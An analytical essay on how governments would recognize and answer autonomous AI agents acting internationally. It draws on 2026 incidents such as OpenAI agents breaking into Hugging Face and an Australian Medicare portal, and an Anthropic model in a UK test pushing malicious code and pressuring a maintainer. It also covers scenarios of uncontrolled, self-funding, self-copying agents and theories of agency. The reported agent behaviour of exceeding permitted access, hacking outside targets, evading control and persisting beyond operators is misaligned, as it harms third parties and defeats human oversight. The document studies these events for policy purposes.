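# How states would recognize and respond to autonomous AI systems acting internationally

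## What does it mean to treat an AI system as an actor rather than a tool?

An autonomous AI system is software that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one. Companies and governments use such systems for programming, research, office work and intelligence analysis. In 2026, several of these systems broke into the computers of outside organizations. Governments have treated them as tools, for which some person, company or state is responsible. Whether a government would ever treat one as an actor, meaning a party with its own aims, is a question for international relations and international law as much as for computer science. Because no state has yet done so, much of the answer has to come from exercises, models and analogy.

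### What an AI agent is

Researchers usually call these systems AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt during tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. The core of an agent is usually a language model, the kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies. Engineers add control software that runs the model in a loop. The model takes in information, picks an action such as running a command or sending a message, receives the result, and picks again.

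Ordinary software and AI agents can both act without a human at the keyboard, but they differ in who decides what to do next. A programmer decides in advance how an online booking service handles a request. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent as something that "has the capacity to decide what actions to take" towards a goal that someone has set. A language model that keeps no memory and pursues no goal from one exchange to the next does not meet that definition.

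An agent's principal is the person, company or state on whose behalf it acts, and whom others can hold to account for it. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, compare the agent to an estate agent or travel agent, who works within the authority a client has granted. The extent of that authority varies considerably. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats autonomy as a scale, from agents that frequently pause for approval to agents that decide and execute alone. The amount of work an agent can do alone has also grown quickly. *Math for AI safety* (2026) estimates that, as of May 2026, the most difficult software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time would take a skilled person roughly sixteen hours, up from seconds in 2019.

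*Math for AI safety* disputes the objection that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs to the human operator alone. It cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, in which hundreds of agents adopted a goal, hacking the site, that came from another AI agent and not from any person. Rickli and Knappe still consider an agent an extension of human agency as long as its broad goals come from people, even if the machine works out every step toward them. Both positions fit the attack, because people had set the agents a test and the plan to break in arose among the agents.

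Neither position depends on whether AI systems are conscious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, that an agent's attack is in essence no different from a chess program beating a human player. Anyone who plays against a chess program has to plan around its moves, whatever they believe about its inner life. A strategic actor is likewise something others must plan around, because it has aims and adapts to what they do. Words such as "aims" invite confusion with persons, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus remarked in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that everyday vocabulary offers few ways to avoid this. A government can still use such words to predict what software will do without claiming that the software has a mind.

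### How an agent's actions cross borders

The obvious way for an AI agent to act across borders is through the internet. It can log in to a foreign computer, exploit a flaw in its software or write to the people who run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, separates an agent's access (to the internet, to cloud computing, to other programs) from its permissions (to run code, move money, open accounts, contact others). It also notes that harm may occur in a country other than the one where a company built the system.

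Computing power can also be rented across borders. An agent whose developer is in one country can run on servers in a second and do damage in a third. Identity checks limit this somewhat, and Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the checks required to access cloud services. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), an openly speculative paper, describes how agents could bypass ordinary providers by using decentralized networks that sell computing by contract to any program able to pay.

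Paying for things is becoming easier for AI agents. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) points out that cryptocurrency converts so readily into goods and services that an agent holding it can in practice acquire resources, including computing. Mainstream firms are also building payment tools for agents. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that Cloudflare, a cloud security company, has begun a closed trial for US buyers and sellers in which agents pay small fees for online services in a dollar-pegged digital currency, without a human signing up for a subscription.

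AI agents can hire people to do physical work. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets agents post paid tasks for people, and its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries. It is hard to establish how many of the employers are AI agents. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes a person who stood in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", although a Hungarian artist had placed the order. The article also cites a count in which 676 of 779 listings were labeled "human", but that label is weak evidence that a person posted the listing. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks and traced 99 to channels built for software, yet all 99 were labeled "human". People can use those channels too,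 so the figure is not a count of autonomous agents either.

### One port and four controllers

Suppose an AI agent gets into the software a container port uses to assign containers to cranes and lorries. The agent runs on rented servers in a third country. Through a marketplace, it hires a local courier to plug a small device into a terminal office's network. The courier believes the client is a logistics firm. Overnight, the agent rewrites the records of where the containers are. By morning the cranes have stopped, food and medicine are stuck in the yard, and ships are waiting offshore. The events at this fictional port are the same in each of the following cases, which differ only in who, if anyone, controls the agent.

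In the state-directed case, a rival government's intelligence service chose the port as a target and can call the agent off. Something similar has happened in espionage. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that its AI model Claude had automated 80–90% of a Chinese spying campaign. An operation can evidently involve very few people and still have someone directing it, so the share of the work that a machine does alone is a poor guide to who is responsible for it.

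In the company case, a business runs the agent for an ordinary purpose, such as getting a client's cargo moved sooner, and the agent breaks into the port's software to reorder the queue, which nobody at the business wanted. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Minor examples are already familiar. Tuquero describes an assistant that, when asked to book a gym class, reserved places weeks beyond the permitted period and pushed another customer off the waiting list. Most of the 2026 break-ins fit the company case because identifiable companies were running the agents.

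In the uncontrolled case, which many writers would call "rogue AI", no person or organization can currently direct or stop the agent. For example, the business may have collapsed while copies of the agent still run on machines whose owners do not know they are hosting it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* outlines another path, in which protected hardware lets an agent generate and seal its own cryptographic keys so that even the person who deployed it cannot extract them. An agent that pays its own bills could then keep running after that person dies.

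*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns against reading too much into such arrangements, because although a digital wallet lets an agent pay without approval, whoever operates the servers can still shut them down. This seems right, and it helps show where the company case ends, since an agent with money in its own name still has a controller if somebody can switch it off. The term "loss of control" does not settle the matter, because researchers use it differently. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, apply it once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which could already be true in the company case. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

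In the self-sustaining case, the agent has no controller, holds resources, and pursues lasting aims. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a system of this type, which earns money online, spends it on computing, and copies itself across cloud providers so that it persists. Entering the port's network would then be one step in a longer plan, perhaps to secure deliveries of computer hardware, and removing the agent from that network would not end the plan.

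Nobody has documented an uncontrolled or self-sustaining system on this scale. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". The two available studies on replication conflicted. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of either outcome, and cover systems from mid-2025 or earlier. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has since added results relevant both to people releasing self-copying agents and to agents copying themselves unprompted. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes such agents as a near-term possibility, but notes that today's agents typically depend on computing that a human operator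 provides.

### Noticing, dealing and granting standing

A government that "recognizes" the agent at the port might be doing any of three things. The first is finding that an AI system is behind the event, a factual conclusion that officials may be slow to reach. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said after the July attack that people associate cyberattacks with nation states and hacker groups, not with a company like OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. The courier at the port could offer little help, since Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on the marketplace have no reliable way to tell whether a human or a machine has hired them. Even if officials establish that an agent rewrote the records, they may still not know whether anyone told it to.

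Practical dealing means planning against a party, communicating with it or negotiating with it without granting it any status. The port's government might divert ships because it expects the agent to move on to the next terminal, or it might feed the agent false container records. It might also write to an address that the agent monitors and offer to leave one server running if the agent gives up control of the cranes. Similarly, a police negotiator can talk to a hostage-taker without conceding any right to take hostages.

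Granting standing is a further step. Diplomats and lawyers generally call this step "recognition", meaning an act or settled practice by which states accept that a party has a certain political or legal standing. Here the government would accept, for instance, that the agent can own the money in its account, or that a promise made to the agent binds the state.

The port's government can notice the agent and deal with it without going that far. In the uncontrolled case, analysts conclude on the first day that an agent is altering the records and that nobody is giving it orders. On the second day, an official exchanges messages with it and two cranes start working again. On the third, engineers delete every copy they can find, as they would any malicious program, and no minister thinks the state has broken an agreement. Dealing with the agent does not require noticing it, because the official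 might have believed throughout that the messages came from a criminal gang.

### Whom a government calls, blames or attacks

States are the main actors in world politics. They control territory and armed forces, make treaties, and are accountable to one another for breaking them. Only states can join the United Nations or bring or defend cases at the International Court of Justice. Insurgencies, multinational companies and other non-state actors matter too, but governments usually deal with them through the state where they are based.

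Sovereignty is a state's final authority within its own territory and its independence from the commands of other states. If a foreign power interferes with a port, sovereignty gives the port's government grounds to object. It also bars that government from sending police to seize a server in another country without that country's consent. An injured government therefore normally has to work through another state, and needs to know which one.

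| Case | Who can stop the agent | Whom the injured government calls | Whom it blames | What it can act against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-directed | The rival government | The rival's leaders | The rival state | The rival state |
| Company | The company | The company and its home government | The company, and perhaps its home state for poor supervision | The company, through regulators and courts |
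| Uncontrolled | Nobody at present | Server owners and the governments of the countries where the servers stand | Whoever built or released the agent | Servers and copies of the agent |
| Self-sustaining | Nobody at present | The same owners and governments, and possibly the agent | Whoever built or released the agent | Servers and copies, along with the agent's money and hired help |

Mistaking one case for another could do serious harm. A government that mistakes the company case for a state-directed one may retaliate against a country whose leaders gave no order. The opposite mistake would let a hostile government pass off its own operation as the work of an AI system that no one controls. Officials may also miss the uncontrolled case because they are not looking for it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that traditional defence planning considers states and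 non-state groups of humans but overlooks a powerful AI system that directs itself. At the port, the stopped cranes would look the same whoever controlled the agent, and the government would probably have to make its first decisions before it knew who, if anyone, did.

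## How did governments respond when AI agents broke into systems in 2026?

The governments that faced AI break-ins in 2026 had an advantage over the officials at the fictional port, because in almost every case a company came forward and said the agent was its own. Governments mostly responded by questioning or criticizing the company or, in Australia's case, planning new rules for it. On the public record, no government negotiated with an agent or offered it any standing, and none publicly blamed the United States, where all the companies involved are based.

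### The break-ins

Nearly all the incidents began as tests that AI companies were running on their own models.

| Developer of the model | Target | When it happened and who disclosed it | Reported harm | Did it cross a border? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Medicare statistics portal of the Australian government | 18 June; Prime Minister Albanese announced it in September | Agent read non-public files and wrote a test file | Yes |
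| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Mid-July; OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July | Agents entered servers with stolen credentials | Both companies are American |
| Anthropic, in a UK government test | A software project and its maintainer | July; UK AI Security Institute | None, by the institute's account | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Outside organizations, in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed them from 30 July to 9 September | Unauthorized access; a malicious package in a public software repository | Unclear |
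| Meta | One company | Meta disclosed it in August | Unauthorized access | Unclear |
| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed it in September | Unauthorized access | Unclear |
| Probably Google and OpenAI | US and Canadian government websites | Researchers' findings became public by 1 October | Attempts failed | Yes for Canada, if the researchers are right |

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, was the first to become public. OpenAI was measuring how well a combination of its models could hack. According to Sibenco, a firm that compiled the summer's disclosures, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for their task, the Associated Press reported (*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*,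 ABC News, 2026). Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and OpenAI in San Francisco, so the injured company and the responsible one answered to the same government, wherever the servers were.

Anthropic followed on 30 July with its first disclosure, that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. By 9 September it had reported a fourth incident. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta also blamed a "misconfiguration" for letting a model onto the internet, where it hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure in September. The Associated Press did not give a country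 for any of these victims, so the incidents cannot be counted as international without further evidence.

Researchers, not a company, supplied the evidence of AI agents' activity on US and Canadian government websites. According to Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026), the agents used aggressive tactics to collect datasets and test the sites for weaknesses. The signs pointed to Google and OpenAI agents, but the researchers could not be confident about who was responsible.

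The Australian case is therefore the only confirmed one in which a company's agent broke into a foreign government's system. Most of the evidence on how states respond across borders comes from this one mild incident.

### How Australia found out

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Australian case to research public spending on medicines, and hacking was not part of the task. The company described the exercise as an internal evaluation in which models looked up answers to questions about Australia, although Albanese assumed it had a commercial purpose.

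The clearest account of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. There it found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public query page, with no account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which it then read back. (The Associated Press dated the breach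 to 18 July, but the prime minister's own statement and the tabled documents both place it in June.)

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), the company said it had spent the time in between establishing the facts and what information the agent had accessed.

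The email went to a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They spent the next working days checking that the flaw was real, and on 15 September the agency reported the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Officials were still not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

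Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, while attending the UN General Assembly in New York, 97 days after the agent entered the portal. OpenAI accounts for the first 83 of those days and the government for the last 14, although there is no sign that OpenAI knew of the breach for about the first seven weeks.

### Whom Australia held to account

In his *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he had spoken that day to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to express "extreme concern". He complained that the notification had taken until 10 September and that it had come as an email to a public mailbox. A company whose own agent had entered a government system could be expected to telephone someone. The complaint about the email is still a little harsh, since OpenAI had used the channel that Services Australia offers to outsiders who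 find security flaws, though those outsiders have not usually used the flaw to enter the server first.

His other measures also concerned the company or Australia's own agencies. A taskforce would review whether existing processes could handle such incidents. The government would take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. A parliamentary committee on AI would examine the incident, and its lessons would inform planned legislation. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website in apparent first*, reported that the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, and that three other government websites might have been affected. Services Australia closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

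OpenAI accepted the role that Australia had given it and apologized. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, it apologized for its models' unauthorized access to government websites and for its handling of the response. In early October, White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had repeated the apology before the parliamentary committee. Anthropic appeared at the same hearing, although the agent was not its own, so the committee was evidently interested in the industry as well as OpenAI.

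Australian ministers described the agent as if it were the culprit. Albanese said that it "didn't accept no for an answer", and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the portal's security to a low fence that the agent had scaled. But Marles drew a lesson about developers, calling the incident a warning about technology built without safeguards. He also stressed that nobody had asked the agent to climb the fence. So the Australian government treated the agent's independence as a reason to hold the company to a higher standard rather than to excuse it.

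The taskforce's report, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, took the same approach in more detail. The reviewers called OpenAI's engagement since the disclosure constructive, but judged both the timing and the method of its first notice inadequate. They wanted regulation to give companies incentives for safety as strong as the market's incentives for speed, with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct".

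The reviewers also wanted closer ties with these frontier AI firms. They recommended staff exchanges and advised the government to keep encouraging the firms to set up research and safety work in Australia, in order to "maximise leverage" over them. The reasoning is that developers see more of their models' behavior than anyone else. Australia's experience in September supports this, because its officials needed OpenAI to tell them that there had been a breach and then to explain it. A government that depends on a company for this information has a practical reason to deal with it, whether or not it blames the company for the breach.

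On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government would create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. However, the recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider" a mandatory scheme with time limits, covering misaligned behavior as well as break-ins by agents. The recommendations also include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a report on a small news site. Such offences generally punish an organization for not taking adequate steps to stop wrongdoing, even if none of its managers ordered it. This would suit cases involving AI agents well, because a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone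 at the company intended the break-in. None of this is law yet, and the government expects to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The United States and the European Union

Unlike Australia, the United States was home to all the companies, and some of the known or possible victims were also American. US officials disagreed about how much responsibility the companies should bear.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face break-in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it. President Trump resisted calls for greater oversight but announced plans for an AI czar and a task force. These responses all concern the companies, but some would demand much more of them than others.

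Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, took a narrower view at a hearing in September. He told Hawley that the bureau should go after people who had created such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He did not want to punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then altered and spread. Both cases involve a human criminal, and there does not seem to have been one at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google, so under his approach the FBI would have nobody to pursue for most of the 2026 break-ins. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, took a broader view, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. As of 24 September, the FBI had announced no investigation, according to ABC News.

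US lawyers generally agreed that a criminal case would be difficult. Breaking into a computer system is an offence, and if an OpenAI employee had done it, the company would be liable. But the law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, an Agence France-Presse report, argued that the law does not yet treat an AI agent as an employee. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness, meaning that the company was substantially certain the crime would occur and went ahead anyway.

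These experts considered a civil claim more promising because the burden of proof is lower. Some favor strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage its escaped agent causes, however careful the company was. Others prefer a negligence test, under which a company is liable if it failed to take reasonable care against something it could have foreseen. Calo said that OpenAI might be able to argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in, but that later companies would struggle to do so now that such break-ins have happened. Nobody has tested either theory on the most prominent case. Hugging Face's Delangue said that there should be a way to hold companies accountable, but that his company would not take legal action for now.

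The European Commission treated the break-ins as a regulatory matter. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests like these. If the Act does apply, the Commission could penalize an American company for an agent's conduct without the US government's help and without showing that the agent had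 attacked a European government, which would be unusual among the responses so far.

### Did anyone turn to Washington?

Australia called the company, but there is no record that it also called the company's home government, as the port's government might have done. Albanese did not mention the US government in his opening statement in New York, and neither the Associated Press nor Reuters reported any approach to it in their coverage of the announcement. Allies often raise awkward matters in private, so an official may still have contacted Washington.

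Australia may have had several reasons not to bother. OpenAI had admitted the breach, was answering questions and could fix the problem itself. Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive", and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. Australia is also a treaty ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it, so its officials had little reason to suspect an American operation. When a reporter at the press conference asked whether a state was behind the incident, OpenAI had already been in touch with the Australian government for two weeks.

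A less friendly government would probably not have reacted the same way. Suppose the same agent had entered a Chinese or Iranian ministry, or a Chinese company's agent had entered the Medicare portal. Security officials would find it hard to verify an email explaining that an internal evaluation had gone wrong, and they would have to consider that it was a cover story. They might well complain to the other government first. No such case had become public by early December 2026, so this is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat Australia's restraint as the normal response.

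States did discuss the wider problem together at a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, the same day in New York as Albanese's announcement. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the ambassadors, and Altman and other executives urged the United Nations to find a way to regulate the technology. Companies were the main source of information about what the agents had done, even in a body made up of states.

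### Responses that do not fit

Australia broadly treated the break-ins as company failures, and the European Commission was preparing to do the same. That description fits some other responses less well.

In Britain, the agent was being run by a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July, it was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. It could not blame Anthropic alone, since its own staff had set up the test, and it investigated both the incident and the model's behavior. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a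 real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. If the maintainer had been abroad, another government could have had a complaint against Britain as well as against an American company. How far a state is responsible for an agent that its own officials are running is a question for international law.

The attempts on US and Canadian government sites are a different kind of exception, because the researchers could not confidently establish whose agents were responsible. A Canadian minister who wanted to follow Albanese's example would not have been sure whether to call Google or OpenAI. This uncertainty mattered little because the attempts failed. If an attack succeeded against something more important than a website, the same uncertainty would make it much harder to treat the event as a company's failure.

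Australia's reviewers also faulted the government's own procedures for cyber incidents. They concluded that these procedures worked well against deliberate attackers but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because officials were unsure whether the breach was something new, nobody considered early on what it meant for policy or strategy, and it stayed for days with technical staff who were checking a software flaw. The case shows that a government may be slow to notice that it is dealing with an AI system, even after receiving a signed email from the developer.

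The same review comes closest in the official record to planning against agents themselves. It advises Australian agencies to assess how autonomous threats could change which targets are attacked and by what routes, and it recommends retiring old technology and taking systems off the internet where possible. This advice concerns how agents behave, whoever owns them. It is the most basic kind of practical dealing, since it does not depend on the agents having lasting aims or on anyone being able to talk to them.

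## What do theories of international relations count as an actor, and what is recognition?

Australian ministers spoke of OpenAI's agent as if it had decided for itself what to do, and then held the company responsible. Scholars of international relations talk about states in a similar way. They write that France wants one thing and fears another, but when pressed, most are reluctant to say that a state is really a person, as Wendt (2004) observed in *The state as person in international theory*. Their reasons for calling states actors matter for AI systems because a state also has no body or brain of its own.

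Research on AI and security has mostly not addressed the question. In the literature review *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode (2024) finds two approaches to technology in strategic studies. Some scholars treat it as a neutral tool that states use for their own ends, and others treat it as a force with its own logic that states can only adapt to. Neither approach allows for the possibility that a particular AI system has aims.

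### Why scholars treat states as agents

Wendt uses "person" for what most of the field calls an actor. In the usual model, a rational actor has a single identity that lasts over time, beliefs about its surroundings, consistent desires that move it to act, and the ability to choose rationally between options. Wendt notes that this model applies to animals and machines as well as people. He argues that states really are purposive actors of this kind, not just convenient fictions. A state can do things that no individual can, such as waging war or imposing sanctions. It can also keep the same intention when the people who carry it out change, or when some of them do not share it. Wendt also thinks it would be a miracle if theories that treat states as actors explained so much but referred to nothing real.

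*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, questions whether any state is in practice the perfect corporate agent he describes. The objection is fair, since ministries often work against each other, but it mostly suggests that agency comes in degrees. A government can still plan around a divided rival, though it should expect more surprises.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact account in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and List extended it to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An agent needs internal states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs, internal states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as goals, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) notes that List and Pettit consider these three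 conditions sufficient as well as necessary, so their definition doesn't require a body or feelings.

The idea that a group could have a belief of its own may seem odd. Suppose a cabinet of three ministers will send the navy to a blockaded port only if the threat is real and the navy can remove it.

| Minister | Is the threat real? | Can the navy remove it? | Send the navy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
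| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers contradict each other. To act coherently, the cabinet needs a rule, such as voting on the two reasons and accepting whatever follows from them. Under that rule it will send the navy, although two of its three ministers are against doing so. List cites formal results showing that, more generally, a group cannot always stay consistent if it takes its view on each question from its members' views on that same question. A weakness of the account is that minister B, if B foresees the outcome, can prevent it by pretending to think that the threat is not real, so predicting what the cabinet will do requires looking at the ministers as well as the group.

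List suggests that a group agent can be seen as an AI system with social instead of electronic hardware. If so, the same three conditions should apply to both. Whether language models have anything like beliefs is disputed, partly because they may give inconsistent answers when a prompt is reworded. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), List cites evidence that they do, including a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. The evidence for goals comes more from behavior. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out that an AI agent tries another approach to a task when one fails, and that it makes many decisions that no person has considered.

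### Planning around a party without blaming it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test of agency that does not require looking inside the system. People can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and goals it would have if it were a rational agent, a method Dennett called the intentional stance. He counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" by this last method as an intentional system, whatever it is made of. List more cautiously treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than its definition.

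Engineers at the fictional port can test what the agent is trying to do by restarting a crane, even if they know very little about its code. They can predict that an agent trying to keep the cranes idle will lock any crane they restart, while an agent trying to move one client's cargo sooner will leave a crane alone if it is unloading that cargo. If predictions like these keep succeeding, and a simpler explanation, such as a script that sends the same command every ten minutes, does worse, the government has good reason to plan around the agent's aims.

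A strong impression of agency is not enough to make something an actor. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, recounts a test of a mine-clearing robot modelled on a stick insect, which lost a leg each time it blew up a mine. When it was dragging itself forward on its last leg, the colonel in charge called the test inhumane and stopped it. The robot was not especially sophisticated, and the colonel's sympathy did not help predict what it would do next.

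Blaming a party requires more than being able to predict it. Erskine defines a moral agent as one that can understand what it ought to do, reflect on its reasons and act accordingly, so that others can reasonably assign it duties and hold it to them. Small children are not moral agents, even though their parents have to plan around what they do. List likewise treats moral agency as more demanding than intentional agency. A state can also blame a party that it doesn't need to outmaneuver. Australia blamed OpenAI for the breach of the Medicare portal, but the company was already apologizing and answering its questions.

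A government facing an AI system must therefore judge separately whether the system is a strategic actor, which affects what the government should expect and prepare for, and whether it is a moral agent, which affects whom the government can sensibly condemn or punish. An official who confuses the two might decide that a developer is blameless because its system chose its own targets. Erskine calls this kind of mistake "misplaced responsibility" and worries about it more than about machines that escape human control.

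### Erskine's three kinds of agent

Toni Erskine, a professor of international relations at the Australian National University, compares human, institutional and synthetic agents. She starts with people, whose reasoning is limited, inconsistent and influenced by emotion. Most adults still count as moral agents, so moral agency cannot require very good reasoning.

She then argues that some organizations meet this standard. An institution qualifies if it has an identity that is more than the sum of its members' and lasts over time, a decision-making structure, ways of turning decisions into action, and a conception of itself as a unit. The decision-making structure must allow the group to commit to a course that differs from its members' own positions, as the cabinet's voting rule did, and to reflect on its reasons. Most states, multinational companies and non-governmental organizations meet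 these conditions. Failed states do not, and neither do the G7 or a "coalition of the willing", which cannot deliberate and act as single bodies.

Erskine reasons that if organizations can be moral agents without consciousness or emotions, then lacking these does not disqualify machines. In her view, machines fall short because they lack "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise the code they started with, act for reasons of their own, and genuinely choose to do otherwise. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that can search for, track and attack targets without help, is autonomous only in a weak sense, because it reacts as its programmers arranged.

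| | Human | Institutional | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Soldier, head of government | State, company | None yet, according to Erskine |
| Can it bear duties and blame? | Most adults can | Yes, if it has the right structure | Only with reflexive autonomy |
| Do others owe it concern for its own sake? | Yes | No, but they owe it to its members | No |
| Whom could punishment harm? | The person punished | Its members, such as citizens under sanctions | People who rely on the machine |

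Erskine wrote in May 2024 that the plans and preferences guiding a machine remain those of its engineers, programmers and operators until it can reflect on them and change them independently. This part of the reasoning behind her verdict has since become harder to defend, because many plans that guide AI agents today are not really any person's. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took up a plan that had come from another agent. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent's goals as a product of its training data, the rewards it received in training, its instructions and its surroundings, and they note that the resulting goals may match nobody's intentions.

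The plans may still not be the machine's own in the sense that Erskine requires, because an agent can depart from its developer's wishes without considering whether it should. Anthropic called its own models reckless after the 2026 break-ins, and the model in the British test attacked no less often when told that its target was real. This behavior shows persistent pursuit of a goal but little sign of weighing that goal against a duty. Better programming skills would not prove that a system's plans are its own, since it could rewrite its own code simply to score higher on a task.

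List's work on free will challenges a different part of the case against AI moral agency, the claim that a programmed machine cannot choose otherwise. He holds that free will requires goal-directed agency, alternatives to choose from, and control over the resulting action. Human brains are also made of mindless parts that follow physical laws, he argues, so the workings of a computer do not rule out choice when we describe the whole system in terms of its beliefs and goals. This argument seems persuasive, but the ability to choose is at most a precondition for moral responsibility. Erskine's conclusion that AI systems are not moral agents still looks right, though more because of how they have behaved than because their plans belong to someone else. Whether they are strategic actors is a largely separate question.

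Erskine warns that the motives that lead people and states to hold back in war might not move a future synthetic moral agent, because it would feel no pain, have no sympathy for an enemy and not care how other states saw it. She also doubts that it would show restraint to receive it in return. That doubt may go too far, since an AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, as Arbel and colleagues stress. It could therefore have a reason to want its servers left alone even if it cannot suffer.

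### How states recognize one another

Wendt distinguishes two ways something can become a person. It can have certain internal properties, such as the ability to form beliefs and act on them, or a society can accept it as a person. Medieval European courts treated animals as persons in the second sense when they put them on trial, with juries and punishments, although the animals could not understand the proceedings. Among states, Taiwan has an effective government but most other states do not recognize it, while Somalia kept its recognition when no government controlled its territory.

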